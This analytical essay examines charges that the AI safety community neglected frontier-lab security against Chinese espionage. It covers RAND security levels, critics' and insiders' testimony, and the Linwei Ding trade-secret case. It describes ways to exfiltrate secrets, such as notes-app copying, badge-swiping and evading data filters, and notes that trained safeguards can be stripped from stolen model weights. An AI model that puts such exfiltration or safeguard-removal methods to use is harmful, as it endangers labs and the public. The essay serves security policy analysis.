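# Did the AI Safety Community Neglect Lab Security Against Chinese Espionage?

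## What the charge claims and what the labs have to protect

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The AI safety community, which is partly inside these labs, consists of researchers, funders and non-profits who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and work to prevent one. Since 2024, critics have accused this community of worrying about what the models might do, and about getting along with Chinese scientists, while neglecting the obvious danger that Chinese intelligence could steal the models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the labs are exposed in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

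The charge combines three claims. The first is that Chinese state espionage against frontier labs is a serious danger. The second is that the labs are poorly protected against it. The third is that safety-minded people knew or should have known this, could have acted, and did not, in part because they favoured openness or cooperation with China.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. The threat could be real and the defences adequate. Or the labs could be poorly defended, and the fault could lie with executives who care little about safety, or with a government that offered no help. The claim about blame is the hardest to establish, because it requires that the safety community knew about the problem, had the power to act and did not, and also that it had a particular motive. A lab that skimps on security to ship products faster has neglected security, but not out of sympathy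 for China. Cooperation doesn't imply carelessness either, since a scientist can sign a joint statement with colleagues in Beijing and still want the models protected from theft.

### Who stands accused

Critics accuse labs that present themselves as safety-focused, safety researchers inside and outside those labs, the philanthropists who fund them, and people who work with Chinese scientists, companies or officials to reduce shared AI risks (known as engagement). One example of engagement is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, where Western and Chinese scientists draft joint statements on AI risk. In other examples, prominent Chinese AI figures took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

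The groups overlap, but they differ greatly in what they can do about security. Only a lab can restrict access to its servers, vet its staff or delay a launch until its defences are ready. An employee can press for those things, and a funder can pay for security research or attach conditions to its money. A professor who attends a dialogue with Chinese colleagues can do very little about a lab's security beyond being careful about what he says.

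Some people in AI safety partly agree with the charge. A member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in the 2025 essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* that people in AI and AI safety "have not considered many of the important implications" of lab security for catastrophic risk. This is one researcher's impression, not a survey finding, and it is more about what people had thought through than what they did. Others objected to the argument's national-security framing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacked it as a dangerous narrative that makes the world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. Someone can hold that view and still favour better lab security, but a critic could fairly take it as a hint of why some people did not welcome the subject.

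### What there is to steal

Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies that file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the estimated cost of running such a model at half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the file. The file's size helps the defender, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and a security team has a chance of noticing a copy leaving the network. Most employees can also do their work through a narrow interface that never lets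 them read the whole file.

Algorithmic secrets are less bulky. They are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and a person can carry many of them in memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, includes among them new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, progress in such methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year.

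Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen method doesn't provide a model to run, but the thief can apply it to every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it. Anyone who had obtained this technique before publication could have made each of their own language models far more usable. A criminal gang therefore has more use for weights, while a well-equipped Chinese lab might value methods just as highly.

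The labs and their parent companies also own hardware and infrastructure designs, including chip layouts and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A thief who takes these can train a model faster or more cheaply, but doesn't get a finished one.

### How it could leave the building

A spy's most direct route is an insider, someone with authorised access who steals, leaks or sabotages. An intelligence service can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Outside hackers exploit stolen passwords, badly configured systems and software flaws, including "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about. China has a particular advantage with zero-days, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, an early 2025 talk by Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND weights report. They said that Chinese law makes anyone with a presence in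 the country report such flaws quickly to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Spies can also get in through contractors who hold sensitive information or through the open-source code that most AI development relies on.

A rival can also acquire secrets by hiring an engineer who knows them. The hiring itself is lawful, and it can be hard to distinguish general skill from a former employer's secrets. Loose talk is a related problem. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence above every other category of threat to algorithmic secrets, counting indiscretions at conferences and parties as part of that threat, along with trained spies.

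Distillation does not belong on this list, although writers often include it. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. This requires many outputs, which the copier can collect through the same public interface that paying customers use, without access to the weights. Just Security, an American law and policy outlet, calls distillation a well-established and often legitimate technique, but in the same article describes Chinese labs' use of it as industrial-scale theft. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* counts it as part of a campaign to steal technology. RAND's 2024 report, which covered mimicry as well as copying, listed distillation among the attacks.

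Distillation and weight theft require largely different defences, although there are reasons to group them. Someone distilling a model may break the lab's terms of use and hide behind false accounts, and the lab loses part of its lead in either case. To limit distillation, a lab can cap queries, check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns of questions. Even a lab whose weights no intelligence service could steal would still be open to distillation. OpenAI's claim in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models was therefore evidence about how OpenAI policed its customers, but gave outsiders almost no evidence about whether anyone could take the weights.

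### Safety and security

Safety work shapes what a model does, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. Security work controls who can get access to the model, which includes stopping outsiders from copying it.

A developer's safeguards do not survive the theft of a model's weights. Filters on questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, and the power to close an account all depend on the model running on the developer's servers, and a thief runs the weights on his own. Other safeguards, such as the model's habit of refusing some requests, are trained into the model, but someone who holds the weights can undo much of that with some further training. Lahav called it "fairly straightforward" to remove many such protections and concluded that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". The developer also cannot repair or recall a stolen copy.

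The charge stings because safety people have to answer it by their own standards. Even someone who doesn't care about rivalry between America and China has reason to fear a dangerous model with its safeguards removed.

### Five levels of protection

Whether a lab is "badly defended" depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, and matched each to an attacker with a rough budget.

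| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
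| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker, and an SL5 system as one for which somebody could plausibly claim this. SL5 corresponds roughly to state-proof security, meaning protection that should hold against a leading intelligence service's priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, so falling short of SL5 is poor evidence of negligence by itself.

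China appears on two rows of the table. The top cyber powers can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a few targets. Nevo told his audience that a lab would need SL5 to be secure against China, which is right if China makes the weights a top priority. If it treats them as one target among many, SL4 might be enough. A lab can also be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets and give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

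### Two crimes

American law separates economic espionage from ordinary trade-secret theft, though people often blur the two in public argument. Section 1831 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, applies to anyone who knowingly steals or copies a trade secret, or receives a stolen one, while intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, "foreign instrumentality" or "foreign agent". An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade-secret theft and carries up to ten years in prison.

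To convict someone of trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove the four elements listed in the Ninth Circuit's instruction 23.15, *Theft of Trade Secrets*, which is written for juries in the federal courts of California and neighbouring states. They must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the information, that he intended it to benefit someone other than its owner economically, that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed, and that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The offence doesn't require a foreign government's involvement, so taking designs to a private start-up in Shanghai is the same crime as taking them to a competitor in Seattle.

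Economic espionage adds a link to a foreign state, but a looser one than the name suggests. The Ninth Circuit's instruction 23.14, *Economic Espionage*, defines an instrumentality as any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, so some companies and institutes qualify. Under the court's commentary, judges should use the instruction where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. But the jury has to find that the defendant intended or knew that such a government, instrumentality or agent would benefit, not that anyone in Beijing gave him an order. Prosecutors can charge both economic espionage and trade secret theft over the same conduct. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of the two offences, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes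 With a National Security Question*.

### What evidence can reach which claim

Critics' arguments and insiders' testimony address all three claims. Insiders are most useful on the labs' defences, because they saw the badge readers and shared documents themselves, and least useful on other people's motives.

Court records carry the highest standard of proof. They are mainly evidence about the threat, though they also show what one company failed to notice at one time. They cover only thieves who were caught, and a conviction under section 1832 does not settle whether the Chinese state was involved. Incident reports and company disclosures are evidence about both the threat and the labs' defences, but they are even less complete. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. We would therefore expect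 a thin public record whether the labs were secure or the spies were skilled.

Expert assessments speak to defences. Their weight depends on whether the expert inspected a lab or reasoned from what labs in general do.

The most important evidence for judging blame is what safety organisations published and funded, what the labs promised, and what they then built. The dates matter just as much, because a warning from 2025 cannot show what anyone should have known in 2022.

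## The critics' arguments and the insiders' testimony

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Lock Down the Labs" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He came from the AI safety community, which critics now accuse of neglecting lab security. At OpenAI he belonged to the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Before that he worked at the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Fortune (2025). He later built a hedge fund on the essay's forecasts, so he now has a financial stake in them.

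### From leaked methods to a lost lead

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would gain little without the methods used to train the model. He expected weights to become the most valuable thing to steal once a lab had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which he thought might happen by 2027. But labs were already inventing the methods for building AGI, so he argued that those methods needed protection first. He thought work on securing the weights also had to start right away, because it required new hardware and data centre designs that would take years to develop.

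He measures the methods' value in computing power and estimates a roughly threefold gain each year, close to the figure RAND cites. At that rate, a lab two years ahead would get as much out of its chips as a rival would from ten times as many, and with a four-year lead the factor would be a hundred. He estimates that American export controls raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel out the controls' effect. He also thought the labs were about to run out of internet text to train on (the "data wall"), and that a rival who couldn't steal a solution would be stuck.

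All this depends on Chinese labs not finding the same methods soon by themselves. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on this on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, and that much of what makes a great researcher valuable is intuition that nobody could copy onto a memory stick. Aschenbrenner conceded that China would work out the engineering of large training runs without help. When Patel asked why it couldn't also work out the new training methods, he said "I don't know" and offered a historical analogy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and a colleague got Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, chose heavy water instead, and their bomb project reached a dead end. Secrecy worked in that case, but we can't infer from one case how often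 it would work. Aschenbrenner's fallback argument, that even a lead of six months or a year would matter a lot if AI were improving very fast at the time, seems stronger to me than the analogy.

His evidence that the methods were exposed came partly from what he saw and partly from what others told him. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that the labs did almost no background checks and put few internal barriers between teams. They kept material on commercial cloud services that were easy to hack, their staff talked about work at parties, and outsiders could see in through the office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a job. He judged most labs to be about as secure as a startup, and pointed out that Google DeepMind rated itself at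 the lowest level of its own security scale. From this he forecast that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

The last step in the argument is that espionage undermines safety by shrinking the American lead. If an American lab is a year or two ahead and gets worried about how its newest system behaves, it can spend six months on alignment research (making AI do what its makers intend) and still be ahead. If the lead is only a month or two, pausing risks defeat, and Aschenbrenner expects both sides to skip precautions. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could put thousands of copies to work at once and eliminate the American lead.

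Aschenbrenner also answers several objections. Some people say that strict security would slow the labs down too much. He replies that a lab which accepts a 10% slowdown alone loses ground to its American competitors, but if every lab accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its pace and also keeps what it discovers. Others would rather rely on innovating faster than China can steal. He doubts that this is safe, since China may be able to build larger data centres faster and could win if the two countries were level. To people who think defence is hopeless, he replies that quantitative trading firms often keep their secrets for years, even though a competitor could learn them in an hour's conversation. The labs could copy such firms at once, but he thinks that holding off an all-out Chinese effort would take the government, with isolated data centres guarded like military bases, staff with security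 clearances, and testing by the National Security Agency.

### Whom Aschenbrenner blames

When the labs face hard choices about security, Aschenbrenner writes, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest." His point about the 10% slowdown explains why, since no company wants to be the only one slowed down. In the interview he also blamed ignorance, saying that smart people underrate espionage because they don't realise how far states will go. When he raised the subject, he said, people told him either that they were already secure or that security was impossible.

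The chapter does not single out safety researchers. One footnote even thanks Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for recommending a Soviet defector's book about military intelligence, so at least one senior person there had thought a little about how states spy. Aschenbrenner comes closest to blaming anyone's ideals in the Szilard story, in which Fermi and other physicists resisted secrecy because they were attached to open science. AI researchers, who until recently published nearly everything, may well have shared that attachment. But Fermi objected to secrecy itself, not because he wanted to stay on good terms with Germany.

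Patel also asked Aschenbrenner why America shouldn't simply cooperate with China. He answered that a deal to slow down just before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be fragile, because whoever broke it three months early might win outright. He compared it to an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons, under which one hidden bomb would upset the balance. Two countries that cut their arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 can tolerate some cheating, he said, because a few thousand more would not change who can destroy whom. His argument is that a treaty wouldn't work, which doesn't imply that the people who want one neglect security.

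His one accusation about dealings with Beijing was against executives, and the motive it implied was money. He said he had heard from multiple people that OpenAI's leadership once had a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He also said that this was before his time and that he had never seen the memo, so the claim is hearsay.

### The memo and the dismissal

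Aschenbrenner described his dismissal in the same interview, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* sets out the sequence of events. He wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board "hassled leadership about security", the leadership told him it was very unhappy, and HR gave him an official warning. He says HR called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", an account that Futurism's *Puppet Masters* also relays.

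OpenAI fired him several months later, reportedly for leaking. He says he had shared a document on preparedness, safety and security measures with some external researchers, with sensitive material removed, and that people at OpenAI commonly did this. The company told him the document was sensitive because it mentioned planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replies that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. Before the dismissal, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI and security, and about whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Sam Altman's return after the board removed him as chief executive.

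OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so this account of its reasons comes from him. He says the company told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning", which implies that the shared document would have got him into some trouble even without the memo. I find it easy to believe both that OpenAI thought he had leaked and that it was more willing to punish him because he had gone over the leadership's heads.

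The story fits poorly with the charge against safety people, because a member of a safety team wrote the warning and the resistance came from management. HR's alleged response is the one part of the story that supports the idea that squeamishness about China got in the way. If staff fear that any mention of Chinese espionage will sound prejudiced, their company will handle the subject badly. But this fear of seeming racist has no obvious connection to scientific dialogue or safety research.

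### Gladstone's hundred interviews

Others had collected such complaints before Aschenbrenner. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, and they investigated the labs with the State Department between 2022 and early 2024. They found researchers working with powerful models in places like Starbucks, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that people were also running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

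In their best-known anecdote, an AI worker asked a security official at one lab about Chinese theft, and he said the lab wasn't worried because no similar models had appeared in China (Tech Newsday, *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*). This reasoning is poor because a thief may hide a stolen model, or take methods that only show up in products a year or two later. A good Chinese model doesn't prove theft either. The story suggests that one official at one unnamed lab misunderstood his job. The account is also indirect, since an insider relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris, who told the newspaper.

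Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, went much further and wrote that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, lawyers, data centre builders, and researchers and executives from the top labs. They say they drew on a network of insiders built up over four years, and that Silicon Valley gossip is surprisingly reliable "if you know the right people". This is a sensible way to find people with secrets to tell, but it produces a skewed sample of lab employees, because someone who thinks security is a scandal has more reason to talk to investigators than someone who thinks it's fine. We also can't tell from the total how many of the interviewees had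 worked inside a lab.

Their strongest evidence is what they saw themselves. In November 2024 they toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's own head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. The finding is specific and comes from people with relevant experience, but it concerns sabotage rather than theft, and one operator said that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that other weaknesses may be impossible to fix later, leaving dozens of sites that nobody can bring up to the necessary standard.

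The report's most serious allegation rests on much less evidence. Lab insiders told the brothers, during the earlier inquiry, that state hackers were regularly stealing leading models' weights. If that is true, the threat is real. But Harris and Harris give no lab, date or method, so readers cannot check the claim. In a footnote they support it with public cases, such as a Chinese group's phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key. These cases show that China tries hard to steal from large technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but none shows that it has obtained a frontier lab's weights.

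The interviews are more useful on the question of blame. Harris and Harris say that executives at some top labs were shutting down their own researchers' calls for better security. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the leadership understood the danger and didn't care, because nobody gets fired for bad security, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. He added that this was "just my guess". Another researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour of a lab and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier research. So some lab employees were worried before Aschenbrenner's essay came out, and worried enough to tell outsiders. By this account, their bosses had heard their concerns. We don't know which labs these were, and it matters a great deal whether they included the ones that advertise their concern for safety. The brothers also report that most labs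 had improved their security somewhat by 2025.

### Critics who want a different policy

Aschenbrenner's chapter also quotes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI safety regulation. In 2024, Andreessen compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese and said that bribing the cleaning crew to plug in USB devices would be enough to get in. He added, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated", and supposed that China was downloading the labs' research and code every night.

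He called it an assumption, and it should be treated as one. The claim also suits his politics. If China already has everything, holding back American models for fear of what others might do with them looks pointless, and the labs' talk about dangerous technology looks insincere. He could still be right, but he was an investor guessing about companies he didn't run.

The phrase reappeared in August 2025 in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold for War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and security. Arnold (2025) says that "as things stand now" the labs are "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", using quotation marks but not naming Andreessen in the text. He relies on Gladstone's report for the details. A reader could easily take the article for independent confirmation of what Aschenbrenner and the Harris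 brothers had said.

Arnold's argument still bears on responsibility, because he criticises the head of a safety-focused lab by name. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a federal rule requiring labs to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold thinks this is right as far as it goes, but that disclosure can't stop a spy. He wants rules that get stricter with a model's danger. The riskiest models would get something close to military protection, with government-audited data centres, vetted and cleared staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He considers Amodei's remedy too weak but doesn't accuse him of ignoring the threat, and notes that Amodei has publicly called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern. Arnold also criticises the Trump administration's light-touch policy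 and those who defend it, whom he lists as "labs and their lobbyists, innovation-focused policymakers, and some conservatives".

Heiding and Inglis blame Silicon Valley for preferring speed to security, and Washington for responding weakly to decades of theft, in a Foreign Affairs article that QOSHE reproduces in full as *America's Endangered AI* (2026). They describe how Chinese hackers stole patents and know-how from the Canadian firm Nortel before it went bankrupt, and how a Chinese customer stole American Superconductor's wind-turbine software and sold it back to the United States inside its own turbines. They also cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and observe that the United States failed to protect its assets in every one. That is true by definition because the catalogue includes only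 successful thefts, so it can't be used to estimate how often an attack on an AI lab would succeed. It does show that China has long stolen from strategic industries, which makes it hard to see why AI would be an exception.

Heiding and Inglis write about the labs' poor defences, but their example of good practice is Anthropic, a lab that calls itself safety-focused. Anthropic reportedly requires several employees, each holding a separate key, to approve any access to its most sensitive weights. Heiding and Inglis want the government to reward other labs for doing the same.

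The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explained the labs' weak security without accusing anyone of bad faith (IFP 2025). In a filing to the federal government, it said that leading developers take national-security risks seriously but are racing one another, and that a lab that paid for enough security to stop top Chinese state hackers might fall behind. It called this a market failure and asked the government to help. This is the same as Aschenbrenner's 10% argument, and I think it is the most persuasive explanation any of these writers offers, because competition would leave labs badly defended even if everyone in them were worried about China.

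### Coxon's 90%

The newest testimony comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the two companies were racing towards AI that can improve itself. In October he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China already has spies inside both companies.

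According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), the former researcher supported his claim by saying that people inside the companies talk about espionage, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies do no background checks even though they are building what could be a superweapon. He called the matter serious but named no suspects, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and admitted that he was not a specialist in security procedures. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he described the checks as "minimal" rather than nonexistent.

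The figure is less informative than it sounds. If each of a company's 2,300 employees independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting to Chinese intelligence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2300, or about 90%. I made these numbers up, and Coxon did not say that he reasoned this way, but a person could reach his figure like this without having seen anything suspicious at work. The claim would also be true if the only informant worked in sales and never got near the weights.

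Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, replied that the statement seemed really irresponsible. He was objecting to making such a claim in public without evidence, and the claim could still be true. He may have had in mind the harm to researchers from China, since an accusation without names casts suspicion on all of them. They make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do, according to the think tank MacroPolo, which Antena 3 cites. Coxon himself expects that the labs will probably have to stop employing Chinese nationals, which he called a little sad, "because they're my friends" (in translation).

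Coxon argued that if China can steal American advances whenever it likes, an American lead is worth little, and slowing down the American labs would slow China down too. He therefore wants an international agreement on how much effort goes into making AI smarter and how much into safety research. Jeremie Harris had started from nearly the same premise on the podcast Limitless, where he bet on America to build AGI first and said that China would then steal it at once. But Harris and his brother want a secured American project. Whatever one thinks of Coxon's evidence, he is a safety-minded insider who favours international agreement and is also loudly alarmed about Chinese spies, which is hard to reconcile with the charge against the safety community.

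### What the witnesses could have known

Aschenbrenner, Arnold, and Heiding and Inglis all say that the labs are badly protected, but none of them attributes this to a desire to cooperate with China. Harris and Harris point to executives and the habits of Silicon Valley. These writers therefore don't support the accusation against advocates of dialogue. To support it, a witness would have to describe something like a meeting where somebody argued against a security measure for the sake of relations with Chinese colleagues. The closest evidence in this testimony is the HR warning, and the account of it comes from the man who received it.

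Former employees are better placed to describe a lab's daily habits than to say whether it has spies, since a competent spy hides from colleagues and researchers don't normally see the security team's logs. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Coxon in 2026 both describe very little vetting, and Coxon had worked at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. I would give their accounts real weight, though a company can run checks its staff never notice. One of Gladstone's sources said that people in his lab called it "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did, but this joke shows only that the staff found such spying plausible.

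The testimony may also come from fewer people than it appears to. Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen, Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and Arnold uses both Andreessen's phrase and Gladstone's findings. Gladstone's anonymous insiders worked at the same few labs, and some of them could since have spoken under their own names.

We also cannot tell whether the silence of insiders who have not spoken makes the labs' security look better or worse than it is. A security team that caught an intruder would have good reasons to keep quiet, which would make the labs look worse. But people who knew of problems may have kept quiet too. A group of current and former OpenAI employees said in June 2024 that many of them feared retaliation for raising concerns, and Gladstone's sources described labs trying to crack down on researchers suspected of talking to the government.

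## What prosecuted thefts of AI trade secrets show

Aschenbrenner, Coxon and Gladstone's informants all talked about Chinese spying without naming a spy, but a prosecutor has to name someone and prove what he took. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of stealing AI secrets to benefit the Chinese government. Seven months later the judge overturned the espionage part of the verdict for lack of evidence but left the theft convictions in place. The trial produced an unusually detailed account of how an employee got AI secrets out of a large American company.

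### Fourteen thousand pages through a notes app

Ding came to California from China in 2010 to study, and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in May 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs its large AI models. Thousands of chips work together there, including graphics processors (GPUs) that Google buys and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that it designs itself. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that house them and the software that distributes work among the chips.

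The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business that covered the trial at length, reports that Ding began writing to a recruiter in China in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six Chinese companies, but none had hired him. The recruiter had more success introducing him to Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu Lianzhi, who was looking for a chief technology officer. The two men spoke by video in May 2022, and Ding made his first uploads on 21 May.

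He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account. He did this with 129 files on the first day and continued until 2 May 2023. In total he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed trade secrets in 105 of the documents, on roughly 2,400 pages, which is why some accounts of the theft give a much smaller figure.

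The seven categories of trade secrets were all infrastructure designs. They covered the components of the TPU chip, the design of TPU and GPU machines, the software that makes thousands of chips act as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. No category included model weights or methods for training a more capable model.

### Two undisclosed jobs

Yuan offered Ding the job in June 2022 at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, with a bonus and shares. In August he asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library, but Ding put him off. When Yuan asked whether there were confidentiality requirements, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge no longer was after a person left the job. Ding was still working at Google and had been uploading the documents for three months.

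Ding flew to China at the end of October 2022 and stayed until late March, meeting investors on Rongshu's behalf while still a Google employee. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training large language models. Three investment firms turned them down, one of them because there was too little detail about implementation. Ding resigned from Rongshu in April 2023, and by the end of May he was acting as chief executive of his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

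He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing incubator that grew out of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme. Prosecutors said that he supported the application with a video of Google technology, which he presented as his own, and a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met. They said he set up a Gmail account in the man's name, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus's planned call to the supposed referee. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake in the company. In November 2023 he told its investor conference in Beijing that he would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google did not know about either company.

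Around the start of December, Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese authorities use such programmes to attract people working abroad by offering salaries, research money and other incentives. Ding wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

### What Google's monitoring missed

Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, records of file transfers, and software meant to detect confidential data leaving the company. Prosecutors had a legal reason to list these measures in the indictment, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Google also had an alarm that was triggered when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, and it automatically limited network access for staff travelling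 in China.

Ding got around these measures without hacking. While he was in China in December 2023, his intern swiped Ding's badge at the office on at least three days. His laptop's internet address should have shown that he was abroad, but Google did not flag the mismatch. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the data filter also failed, because pasting text into Notes removed the authors' names and folder locations it used to recognise confidential documents. The logs recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, too many for anyone to spot Ding's by eye.

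Google's response once it did notice something is harder to excuse. In early December its security staff saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, some of them containing information about employees, and worried that he might leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Fuller closed the case. Google already had records of Ding's earlier uploads, but found them only three weeks later, when it searched his activity history. The same search on 8 December would probably have uncovered the whole theft.

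An outside tip prompted the later search. In the last days of December, someone who has not been publicly identified told Google about the MiraclePlus presentation. Ding had just resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google cut off his access and collected his laptop, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January. Google's own monitoring had caught only the 66 files, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. The discovery came 19 months after the first upload. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that the work of Google's insider-threat staff was "horrific".

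The Ding case is strong evidence that one very large company, Google, protected one kind of secret badly in 2022 and 2023. RAND's scale places insiders at SL3, well below the levels for state operations, and Ding got past Google's defences with a notes app. The case is much weaker evidence about the security of model weights, which are far too large to take out in small batches as Ding did with his notes.

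### From theft to economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. The espionage counts depended on whether he intended or knew that a foreign state would benefit.

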